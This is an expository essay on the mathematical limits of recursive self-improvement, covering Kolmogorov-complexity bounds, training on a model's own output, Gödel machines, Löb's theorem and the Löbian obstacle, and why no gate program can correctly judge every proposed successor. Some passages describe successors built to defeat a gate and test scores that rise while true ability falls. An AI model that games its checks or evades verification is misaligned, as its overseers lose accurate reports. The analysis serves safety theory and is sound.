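John von Neumann approached the question through machines that build other machines. As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* recounts, he noticed that factories are more complicated than the things they make, whereas living things reproduce and seem to become more complex without limit. He presented his explanation of this difference in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949.

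Von Neumann proposed a critical level of complication below which machines can only make machines simpler than themselves. Above it, they can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his explanation that by "complication" he meant the ability to do difficult things rather than how intricate an object is. He had no exact definition, but he was sure that the threshold had to do with self-reproduction.

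Von Neumann's design combines a machine that builds whatever a tape describes with another that copies tapes, and gives them a tape describing them both. The builder reads the tape and makes a new builder and copier, then the copier duplicates the tape and puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the tape is copied, it does not need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. If someone adds the design of a drill to the tape, the offspring will have a drill, and so will its own offspring. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann wanted machines of this kind to take on more complex tasks as they evolved.

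The design shows that a machine need not be more complex than what it makes, but it doesn't explain where better designs come from. Crossing the threshold makes growth possible without guaranteeing it. Copying alone produces the same machine, so something has to change the tape, and most random changes to a working machine make it worse.

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models. They argue that a system can improve itself fully autonomously only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of the part it is improving. Programs can do this in principle, because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can be written to obtain its own text. But the loop that prints p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on needs only the text of the last predictor and never examines its own. So a system can write an endless series of stronger programs without a description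 of itself, though it may need one to rewrite itself.

### Must a designer be more intelligent than its design?

Alexander uses ordinals to argue that an intelligence explosion may be impossible. He ranks each idealised reasoner by the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a correct label. If reasoner A knows reasoner B's code and knows that everything B believes is true, A can write a program that prints every label B accepts. This program is itself a label for an ordinal higher than any that those labels represent, so A ranks above B.

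A designer would normally know its design's code and want the design to believe only truths. If the designer knows that it has achieved this, the design ranks below it. A series in which each machine designs the next would therefore go down the ordinals, and no such descent can continue forever. From ω, for example, the first step down leads to some finite number, such as a million, and at most a million more steps are possible. Alexander points out that such a series must end even if one rejects his measure of intelligence.

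The result is consistent with the chain of predictors, because a single loop writes them all. Alexander imagines a master agent that forever designs better and better sub-agents, each less intelligent than itself. Like the predictors, these sub-agents can improve forever without reaching the level of a program that encodes how the whole series is made.

Alexander's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the designer knows its design is truthful. Peano's axioms cannot prove their own consistency, but a program that has only those axioms can write down a stronger theory that adds the statement that they are consistent. The program cannot prove that the new theory is truthful, so the argument does not apply. Alexander also describes an exception for two designers who each write half of a machine and keep their code secret from each other. Neither knows the whole code, so the machine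 could be more intelligent than both.

### From premise 3 to the conclusion

Benjayk argues that AI alone could not drive ever-increasing intelligence because no single algorithm is the most powerful (premise 3). The premise is true for predictors, but it doesn't support the conclusion if "ever-increasing" means only that each successor is stronger than the last. The diagonal argument that proves the premise also shows how to build a stronger predictor from the current one, and a loop can repeat that step forever.

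Benjayk is right that even after 100,000 improvements, or infinitely many, a closed chain of predictors remains below some other program. A better seed could start above everything the chain will ever reach. But that seed is also an algorithm, so its existence isn't evidence that finding it requires anything non-algorithmic.

For predictors, a short program can keep supplying better seeds. The argument's conclusion would follow if only a non-algorithmic source could do this, such as the order behind the laws of nature in premise 4. Given the text of any seed that prints only predictors, the program can write the text of the follower, which no predictor in the seed's chain will ever surpass. It can do the same for a seed built by applying this method repeatedly. But it cannot tell, for every seed, whether all the programs the seed prints are predictors. A non-algorithmic source would have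 an advantage here only if it could reliably make that judgement where programs fail.

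## How much can a closed program add to itself?

A closed program can print stronger and stronger predictors forever, but if it prints only predictors, some other program will be stronger than all of them. Kolmogorov complexity measures, in bits, the limit on what a closed program can add to itself. The seed of a closed system determines every successor, so anyone who has the seed can describe a successor by giving its position in the series.

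### The logarithmic bound

Suppose a closed, deterministic seed prints one successor after another. We can describe the *n*th successor with a program that contains the seed and the number *n*, runs the seed until it has printed *n* successors, and prints the last one. The seed's shortest description takes K(seed) bits, and the code for counting and printing adds a fixed number of bits.

The number *n* has about log₂ *n* binary digits, but the program also needs to know where *n* ends and the seed begins. It can start with the number of digits in *n*, writing each bit of this shorter number twice so that an unequal pair can mark its end. Legg gives a total of log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + 1 bits for a code of this kind. So

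K(*n*th successor) ≤ K(seed) + log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + *c*

where *c* is the same for every seed and every *n*.

For *n* = 10¹⁰⁰, log₂ *n* is about 332 and 2 log₂ log₂ *n* is about 17, so after 10¹⁰⁰ successors the complexity can have risen by at most about 350 bits, apart from the constant. That is about 44 characters of text at eight bits each. A program that had printed a successor every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have gained at most about 102 bits, apart from the same constant. Doubling the number of successors raises the limit by only about one bit.

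The actual gain may be much smaller than 350 bits. The number 10¹⁰⁰ can be described briefly as "1 followed by a hundred zeros", so the successor at that position gains far less. Most numbers of that size have no such short description. A successor can also be simpler than its seed.

Yampolskiy mentions an argument that no Turing machine can output a machine more complex than itself, but this claim is slightly too strong. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself and adds 1 to a model number in each copy. The copies are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some copy must be more complex. But complexity does not increase with every generation, because a model number of *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write.

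### Mahoney's model

Mahoney (2008) had started that discussion by asking for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents work out for themselves how to improve. He excluded agents that receive outside information about how to improve, as well as genetic algorithms, where random changes compete under a test the agents did not choose. Three months later, he announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper that defined RSI.

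According to Yampolskiy's account of the paper, a goal is a function that gives each output a score. A program has the goal if extra running time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it. One program improves on another only if both have the same goal and the first scores higher at some time limit, among other conditions. A recursively self-improving (RSI) program starts an endless series in which each program can print the next, which improves on it.

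Programs can meet these conditions without any intelligence. Suppose a program's score is the number it prints, and program *k* prints *k* times its time limit. Each program can print the code for program *k* + 1, which scores higher.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*. Yampolskiy concludes that the programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. But Mahoney defined improvement by score, and in this example the scores rise without limit even though the programs differ only in the number *k*. The growth rate also excludes the knowledge already in the seed, which may be extensive.

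Mahoney's definition was also too broad. In the exchange in Denis (2008), *A model of RSI*, he accepted that there is no difference between a program that rewrites its code and one that changes its data. His definitions therefore counted any program whose output improves with more time as RSI. He wanted to add the condition that RSI uses no outside information that was unavailable at the start, which would exclude machine learning, evolution and human education. His logarithmic limit therefore applies to a process that he deliberately defined as having no source of new information.

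### What follows for predictors

Legg's theorem says that a predictor that learns every sequence with K up to *m* must have a K of at least *m* minus a constant. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* noticed that this can be combined with the limit on what a program can print. If the *n*th successor of a closed seed learns every sequence with K up to *m*, then

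*m* ≤ K(seed) + log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + a constant.

For example, if the seed's K is a million bits, *m* is at most about 1,000,350 for successor number 10¹⁰⁰, apart from the constant.

If the seed prints only predictors, even the extra 350 bits disappear. The follower described earlier learns every sequence that any successor learns, and its code is the seed plus a fixed number of bits. If some successor learned every sequence with K up to *m*, the follower would too, so by Legg's theorem *m* cannot exceed K(seed) plus a constant, however long the chain runs.

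The logarithmic terms matter only if the seed also prints programs that sometimes fail to return a guess. For example, a loop that prints all programs in order of length must print roughly 2ᵐ programs or more before it reaches any given *m*.

This quantifies the gap between an AI and the better seed in benjayk's argument. If a closed seed of a million bits prints only predictors, none of them will learn every sequence with K up to two million, but some program of slightly more than two million bits will. The seed is about a million bits short, and the theorem doesn't imply that those bits have to come from something non-algorithmic.

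The theorem also doesn't imply that a million-bit seed is near its limit. The seed might be junk except for an instruction to guess 0, and its successors could then improve enormously before the limit mattered.

### Does a more intelligent program have to be more complex?

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a Twitter user, Anton, who argued that Kolmogorov complexity makes recursive self-improvement impossible. He took intelligence to be the ability to predict the world correctly, so a more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity and must be more complex itself. Since no program can print one more complex than itself, he reasoned, no program can write a more intelligent successor.

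The post replies that a good predictor can be simpler than a bad one. A program that reasons well from a simple starting assumption may be short, but describing a program that makes thousands of peculiar errors requires listing them. A commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred observed positions and draws straight lines between them. The second stores only the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second is probably shorter, and it predicts better.

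The chain of predictors p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on gives a mathematical example of how a more complex program can be weaker than a simpler one. The predictor q is stronger than all of them and takes a few lines of code. But specifying pₙ also specifies *n*, and most large numbers have no short description, so most of the later predictors are more complex than q.

Another commenter suggests that Anton may have meant a seed that is already the simplest program at its level of ability. A more able program would then have to be at least as complex, and usually more so. But people are unlikely to write such a seed. Their programs contain mistakes and roundabout methods, so a successor can improve on it by removing them.

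### Training on one's own output

Language models suggest a simple closed loop in which one model generates text and its successor trains on that text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) analyse this loop in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Let Q be the probabilities that the first model gives to different texts, and R the successor's. Training penalises the successor for giving a low probability to text that the first model produces. The average penalty is

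H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the first model's output is, and the successor cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The successor with the lowest penalty is therefore an exact copy.

Suppose a model simulates the weather, with rain on 70% of days. If a successor trains on these simulations, its average penalty is 0.88 bits a day if it predicts a 70% chance of rain, and 0.92 if it predicts 80%. Training will push the successor towards 70% even if it really rains on 80% of days, because the successor trains only on the simulations.

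Copying from a limited sample is worse. Zenil and colleagues describe a model in which each generation adopts the frequencies in a random sample of *N* outputs from the previous one. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* in each generation, so with samples of 100 it halves in about 69 generations. This loop is not strictly closed, because the sampling brings in random bits, but they only make the copies less varied.

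The calculation assumes that the successor's only aim is to match its predecessor, so it doesn't apply to a program that generates many candidates and keeps those that pass a test. Zenil and colleagues accordingly argue only that matching one's own output is not in itself a way to improve. A self-improving system also needs a criterion that its current output does not determine, such as a proof checker, a measured running time or an experiment.

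They also discuss the data-processing inequality. If X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. For example, a program that knows today's temperature only from a thermometer cannot extract more information about the temperature than the reading contains. Any random bits it uses must be unrelated to the temperature. Levin proved similar limits for algorithmic information.

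A closed program therefore can't learn more about the outside world than its seed already contains. The inequality limits every method equally, so it doesn't show which method will get the most out of the available information. Zenil and colleagues, who favour searching for short programs that explain the data, accept that this search must obey it too. The inequality also doesn't measure how hard it is to work out a mathematical answer. A closed program can find the millionth prime without learning anything about the world, because the answer is not an uncertain event.

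### Histories that keep adding information

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) draw a more sweeping conclusion in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, a preprint whose lead authors work at the company GaiaLogic. They consider an AI that repeatedly replaces its system of concepts and axioms with a new one. They prove that if the AI has a fixed starting state and fixed computable rules, the history of these systems cannot keep adding irreducible information.

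The proof uses the logarithmic bound, but applies it to the whole history. The starting state, the rules and the number *n* are enough to reproduce all the systems up to the *n*th, so the complexity of the history is at most

K(rules, starting state) + 2 log₂ *n* + a constant.

Hegelich and colleagues then assume that each new system adds at least a fixed amount of information that the earlier ones do not determine. The complexity of the history must then grow in proportion to *n* and eventually exceed the limit. If the rules and starting state take 1,000 bits and each system adds one bit, the contradiction appears at about the 1,020th system, ignoring constants.

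The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumption that information grows in proportion to *n*. The theorem is that a process whose information grows only logarithmically cannot meet this condition. Hegelich and colleagues state the assumption openly and show that a weaker one is enough, under which new information may arrive irregularly as long as the total exceeds 2 log₂ *n* by a growing margin. They also acknowledge that real systems may not satisfy it.

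The endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … shows why the assumption matters. Each theory proves something the previous one could not. But a few lines of code and the number *n* are enough to describe the first *n* theories, so the series adds almost no information in this sense. Whether it counts as "open-ended" depends on whether the term requires new theorems or new information.

Hegelich and colleagues conclude that at least one of four things must change over time: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself, or the outside information available to it. But if fixed rules decide how the first three change, the whole process is still a closed program, and the same bound applies unless something comes in from outside.

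Connecting finitely many fixed AIs does not help, because together they form one larger fixed system. If their combined memory is limited, they must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat themselves. A shared memory that can grow without limit prevents this repetition, but it doesn't add irreducible information unless something outside the group writes to it. One AI may receive information from another that it could not have produced itself, but this exchange adds no information to the group as a whole.

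### Skill that takes computation

The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* accepts that a closed system without true randomness cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity, apart from the small addition for *n*. But it argues that greater complexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for greater ability. Random noise has the highest complexity, and a program that stores random bits becomes more complex without becoming better at mathematics.

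It gives the example of a program that simulates evolution through 10⁴⁴ organisms, by one estimate roughly the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of their competition. The winner is no more complex than the program that specifies the competition, because running that program produces the winner. This holds even if the winner has an intricate body and remarkable abilities.

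A programmer could write the full search for a perfect chess strategy in a few pages, although no real computer could finish running it. The complexity of perfect chess is therefore at most that of the rules plus a little code. A chess program already contains all the information it needs to play perfectly and lacks only the computation.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero showed how much practical skill can come from a small amount of information. It started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go, learned each game by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs of the time. Its neural network contained millions of numbers. But if the random choices in training come from a pseudorandom generator, which calculates random-looking bits from a short starting number, the rules, the training code and the starting number determine the whole network.

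Zenil and colleagues don't count self-play as a closed loop, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed outside the part that learns. But if the program contains them from the start, nothing has to enter from outside. AlphaZero's success shows that a closed program could improve greatly without outside information, at least at a task with short rules and a clear winner. But it could not work out the map of Paris by playing more chess, because the rules of chess don't imply the map.

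*Complexity and Intelligence* accepts that closed programs have a limit even in mathematics, since a mind without senses could probably never find the longest running time among 100-state Turing machines that eventually halt. But the paper argues that senses probably wouldn't help much, because a closed program with enough memory can simulate every observation it might make and its own response to each. The outside world would help only if it revealed answers that no program can compute and the mind already had reason to trust them.

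### Logical depth and epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity gives a perfect chess strategy almost the same value as the rules of chess, because it ignores the time needed to compute the strategy from the rules. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of that time, called logical depth. An object's depth is the least time in which a program close to the shortest possible length can produce it. The definition allows a few bits more than the minimum because otherwise a program that is one bit shorter but much slower could make an object look far deeper than it is.

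A million coin tosses have little depth because their shortest program just prints them. A million alternating 0s and 1s also have little depth. A perfect chess strategy has low complexity, but it is very deep if no short program can find it much faster than an enormous search would.

Bennett showed that a fast, deterministic program cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one. But given enough time, a closed program can keep producing deeper successors with hardly any increase in complexity. Depth therefore describes what AlphaZero gained better than complexity does. Depth doesn't guarantee usefulness, however, since a program could scramble a number for a century and produce something very deep but useless.

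*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes epiplexity as a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It excludes whatever looks random to that learner, even if a short program produced it. For instance, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity. But a learner that cannot work out the generator's seed cannot tell the output from noise, so the output has little epiplexity.

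The paper presents three principles of information theory that look paradoxical once computing power is limited. One is that deterministic processing cannot increase information. For a learner with unlimited computing power, a record of well-played chess games adds almost nothing beyond the rules and the program that produced the games. A real learner may get much more from the games, because it could never have worked them out from the rules in time.

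Another principle is that the order of data makes no difference to the information in it. In practice, data that lists factors before their product is much easier to predict than data that lists the product first. The third is that training a model to predict data only makes it match the data's probabilities. Zenil and colleagues' result about copying relies on this principle, and it is exact only for a successor that trains perfectly.

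*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also describes practical ways to estimate the measure. The estimates differ between sources of data and track how well models perform on later tasks. They point to changes in the data that help models cope with unfamiliar cases. This is evidence that the measure can help in choosing training data, though it does not show that a closed loop could keep producing useful data forever.

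Zenil and colleagues use a simple search to distinguish the information in data from the information a limited learner can extract. Suppose one of 1,024 positions, all equally likely, holds a 1 and the rest hold 0s. The data fully determine the position of the 1, which amounts to 10 bits of information. A learner that can check only half of the positions has a 50% chance of finding the 1 and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise it gains one bit, because it has ruled out half of the positions. On average it gains 5.5 bits, and more computing would give it the other 4.5 without new data.

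### What changes when data or random bits come in?

The logarithmic bound applies only if the seed and the number *n* are enough to reproduce the successor. If the seed also reads a file, the description must include that file, which raises the limit by up to the file's complexity. A single photograph can add far more than the 350 bits that a closed program could gain over 10¹⁰⁰ successors.

Random bits have the same effect on the bound. Suppose a program tosses a coin each time it writes a successor, and every successor stores all the tosses so far. The millionth successor will almost certainly be about a million bits more complex than the seed, while a closed program could gain only about 30 bits. Storing coin tosses does not make a program more intelligent, but the bound no longer rules out large gains.

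Even a shrinking share of real data from outside can correct a model. Zenil and colleagues consider a loop in which each generation mixes some real data with its predecessor's output. If real data make up 1/2 of the first mixture, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. For the error to disappear, the sum of the shares must grow without limit.

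The outside information can come from sources other than human writing. A sensor reading or a failed experiment can correct a model, whereas a large collection of text may add little if the model already encodes its contents. A proof checker need not be an outside source, because its code can be part of the seed. In that case its outputs add no information in Kolmogorov's sense, but they can keep the program from building on false results.

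## Can a program tell that its successor is better?

A program can write a stronger successor without being able to recognise it. A loop that prints all programs in order of length will eventually print every possible improvement, but it cannot pick one out. The loop that prints the predictors p₀, p₁, p₂, … does not need to recognise improvements, because a single human proof shows that its method always produces a stronger predictor. A program that searches more freely, by altering its code or trying new methods, must use a gate to decide whether to accept each proposed successor.

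A gate can accept a successor that is no better or reject one that is better. It can easily avoid the first mistake by rejecting every successor, or the second by accepting every successor, but avoiding both is difficult.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two parts that share its time. One part deals with the outside world, using any standard learning method. The other searches for proofs, from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its goal, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The search has four steps:

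1. The searcher runs many proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, as Levin's search does.
2. Each of these programs writes a proposed rewrite of the machine's code and a proof. It can extend the proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something the machine has observed, so it cannot write an invalid proof.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof states that making the rewrite at a given moment brings a higher expected reward than carrying on without it.
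4. If so, and if that moment has not yet passed, the machine makes the rewrite.

A rewrite can change anything in the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can also change the goal, but only if the new goal is provably better according to the old one.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is the best choice in a limited sense. If the program doesn't make the rewrite, it keeps searching for better ones, so a proof that rewriting now beats carrying on also proves that it beats waiting for a better rewrite. This assumes that the axioms are consistent, and a better program may still exist.

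For example, suppose pressing a lever always brings a reward, and the machine starts with AIXI*tl*, which has a very long set-up phase. A short proof may show that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. If only speed matters from then on, the machine may also delete its proof searcher. A provable improvement in reward can therefore make a program less intelligent.

Hutter's fastest algorithm also searches for proofs, but its search method never changes, so its running time always includes enormous constants. A Gödel machine could speed up its own search, but it would have to find the first useful proof with its slow initial method.

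The machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber did not think this should worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Even some ordinary improvements may be hard to prove. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove the value of making part of its proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they support really are improvements, so the machine has to trust its own axioms. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that limits this trust.

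Löb's theorem applies to any axioms that include basic arithmetic. If they prove the statement "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", they also prove P itself. For example, Peano's axioms can prove "if Peano's axioms prove Goldbach's conjecture, then it is true" only if they prove Goldbach's conjecture. If P is the statement 0 = 1, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

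Suppose a program is to hand over to a more capable successor that uses the same axioms and takes an action only after proving it safe. The program cannot check every action in advance, because it can't predict which actions the successor will consider. It needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

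LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better agent, which does the same, and so on, like tiles across a floor.

A program can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. In the series Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ), T₁₀ proves that T₉ is consistent. A program that uses T₁₀ can therefore trust a proof in T₉ that some checkable kind of accident never happens, because if the accident did happen, T₉ could prove that too and would contradict itself. So the program can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The chain ends with the tenth successor, which uses T₀. Turing's progressions go up the same series.

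Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle:

- **An unspecified number.** The axioms mention a number κ without fixing its value, and include the principle that anything they prove about κ also holds for κ − 1, as long as κ is above 0. If a successor proves that its actions are safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that they are safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the parent's own step makes κ again, so every generation can use the same axioms. But the guarantee runs out after κ steps, and the axioms don't determine how many that is.
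- **Probabilities.** A program can require a high probability instead of a proof. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they calculate, come to trust their own later probabilities. They do so in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes.
- **A different logic.** In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply every other statement, so some of the usual reasoning about self-trust fails. Some useful reasoning fails with it.
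- **A limit on length.** A program can prove that if its successor finds a proof of at most a million symbols that an action is safe, the action is safe. The obvious method is to check every proof of that length. But this means doing the successor's work in advance.

Finding a way to preserve one desirable property in a program's successors may not be enough. *Understanding Trust* warns that such a property rarely carries over by itself, because the argument that it will relies on other properties of the agent, which must carry over too.

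### Alexander's Knight–Darwin law

A similar descent appears in Alexander's ranking of idealised reasoners by the ordinals they can label. A parent ranks above its child if it knows the child's code and knows that the child believes only truths. The parent can label a higher ordinal by pasting the child's code into a larger program. It doesn't have to run the code, which might take far too long.

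Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that no organism can fertilise itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another. Similarly, an endless series of such reasoners cannot have a single parent of this kind at every step.

The argument depends on strong idealisations. Besides knowing the child's code and that the child is truthful, the parent must know every logical consequence of its own knowledge, however long the reasoning. The argument also assumes that neither program has contact with the outside world while it lists the labels it knows.

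A program can print an exact copy of itself, which ranks as high as the original, but Alexander argues that this is not a counterexample to the "law" because the original cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which the logician William Reinhardt proved impossible for a suitably idealised mechanical reasoner. The "law" therefore limits only the successors that a program knows to be truthful, and the program can still create others. Even a successor that ranks lower may be faster than the original and better at practical problems.

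The two-designer exception is also limited. If a single ancestor made both designers and can work out their child's code and truthfulness, the child ranks below that ancestor. In a closed system, the seed is an ancestor of every designer, though it may not know that their work is truthful.

Information from outside is a more promising way for a child to overtake its parent. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns from a mathematics professor it trusts that a certain label is correct. Alexander replies that the parent would rank higher again if someone told it everything the child has observed. But the parent would then also have gained information from outside, and the child may still rank above the parent as it was when it made the child.

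### Why no gate is right about every program

Many gates don't use proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that any gate that is itself a program and always finishes will make at least one of the two mistakes on some program. They use a simple score, in which a program gets 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and gets 0 otherwise. One program improves on another if its score is higher.

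Every gate is wrong about some successor. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, someone can write a successor q that first runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, because Kleene's recursion theorem lets q obtain its own text. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1 and is better than p.

The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what programs do, as long as one possible behaviour ranks above another. For predictors, q can copy the weaker p₀ if the gate accepts q and the stronger p₁ if the gate rejects q. Since the gate always finishes, q always returns a guess. So no gate can correctly compare predictors in every case, even if every program it receives is a predictor.

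Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide in every case whether other programs' behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The newer proof adds an explicit program that defeats the gate.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate's task is no easier if it only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any, rather than judge every candidate. This is true even if the gate can read the code of the program that generates the list. They construct a generator whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. When q runs, it checks which proposal the gate picks from this list. It outputs 0 if the gate picks q, and 1 if the gate picks a copy of p or nothing. So if the gate picks q, q is no better than p, and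 if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

Letting the gate toss coins and make occasional mistakes doesn't help either, if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Suppose the gate tosses ten coins before it decides. A program that tosses no coins could run the gate on all 1,024 possible results and take the majority verdict. That verdict would be right for every pair, which the first theorem rules out. The same argument applies if the number of tosses varies, as long as the gate finishes on every possible series of tosses.

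Keeping the gate's code secret does not restore the guarantee either. Perhaps nobody could write the program q that defeats the gate without seeing its code, but that program still exists. Moser and colleagues add that a proposer may learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from its past ones.

A gate that requires proof, such as the Gödel machine's, never accepts a bad successor if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Although a program can list every improvement provable from the axioms, no program can list exactly the true improvements, because q improves on p only if p never outputs 1, and no general method can confirm this when p runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would give the complete list that no program can produce.

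### What limited tests can guarantee

These theorems rely on programs that may run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the number of candidates, the time for generating each one and the time for running it. The gate runs p and then each candidate within these limits, and picks the first candidate that does better than p. With 1,000 candidates and a million steps for each, running them takes at most a billion steps. If the candidates are generated within their time limit, the gate finds one that beats p on this limited test whenever there is one among them.

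The program q no longer defeats the gate, because the gate takes longer to run than the time limit it sets for candidates. Any q that runs the gate inside itself is too slow and scores 0. The time limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

But the guarantee covers only the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. The table shows their construction for six tasks. The test counts only the tasks that a program solves within the time limit.

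| Program | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Never solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each program solves one more task quickly than the one before it, but loses two slow solutions in exchange. The gate accepts all three changes, although the last program can solve only half as many tasks as the first. This can happen without any attempt to exploit the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't say how much a program could lose between these tests if its proposals adapted to the schedule.

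A test can also leave out what matters for later improvements. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's score on a programming benchmark does not reliably match its potential to improve itself further.

### Can a program certify general intelligence?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to this definition and concludes that no program can decide in every case whether an agent is generally intelligent in this sense, so self-improvement that relies on a program to certify general intelligence cannot work.

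This goes too far, because Rice's theorem covers all programs, however long they run, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If there are finitely many tasks and each ends within a fixed time, a gate can run the agent on all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that a program can calculate the score even when an environment responds at random, provided that there are finitely many possible actions and observations and all probabilities and rewards are exact fractions. For a ten-step task with two possible responses at each step, the program has to consider at most 1,024 histories. The certificate is impossible only if something else is unlimited, such as the number of tasks. A self-improving program may not need the certificate, since a gate only has to compare the successor with its predecessor.

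Majumdar's point about the choice of tasks is more persuasive. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 95% of tasks to count as general, and a particular agent succeeds on 97%. Replacing 3% of the tasks with ones it always fails lowers its success rate to about 94%, so it no longer counts as general. A certificate of generality therefore holds only for a particular mix of tasks.

### Improvement without a guarantee

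Despite these results, a program can still improve by trial and error. Some of Schmidhuber's earlier systems changed themselves without proof that the changes would help, and from time to time undid those that had not led to faster gains in reward. Such a system can make progress even though it sometimes keeps a bad change or discards a good one.

But mistakes can accumulate over a long series of changes. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) studies gates that sort safe changes from unsafe ones by measurable features. If the two groups overlap, a gate can accept fewer unsafe changes only by also accepting fewer safe ones. Scrivens proves that, under some conditions on the overlap, if a gate's chance of accepting an unsafe change in round *n* falls as fast as 1/*n*², for example, the expected number of safe changes it ever accepts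 is finite.

In one of Scrivens's examples, a gate screens a million safe changes, one per round. Its chances of wrongly accepting an unsafe change in each round must add up to no more than 1. If the measurements for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the gate can accept only about 87 of the safe changes. A gate that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000.

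The calculation assumes that the evidence about each change does not improve in later rounds. A gate that runs more tests in later rounds can avoid this limit. Suppose it compares each successor with its predecessor on a series of randomly chosen tasks, and the better program has at least a 60% chance of winning each comparison. The gate accepts the successor if it wins more than half of them. With about 100 × ln(*n* + 1) comparisons in round *n*, the chance of a wrong decision in that round is at most 1/(*n* + 1)². These chances add up to less than 0.65 over infinitely many rounds, and doubling the number of comparisons brings the total below 0.1. Even in the millionth round, the gate needs only about 1,400 comparisons, or 2,800 if the number is doubled.

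So a gate can accept almost every real improvement and still make, on average, less than one mistake in total. This doesn't contradict the theorem about random gates, because the calculation assumes that one program is clearly better at tasks the gate can test. If the improvements become smaller, the gate needs more comparisons. If the tasks leave out something important, the true score can still fall.

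Human designers have no general guarantee that a successor is better either. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and outputs 1 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture would have to be false for this program to improve on one that outputs 0, by Moser and colleagues' score, and nobody knows whether it is false. Moser and colleagues say their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not simply a program that always finishes. But this doesn't show that people judge programs any better. If a program could reproduce a person's verdicts, someone could write a q that defeats that person too.

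## What could a non-algorithmic source of order be?

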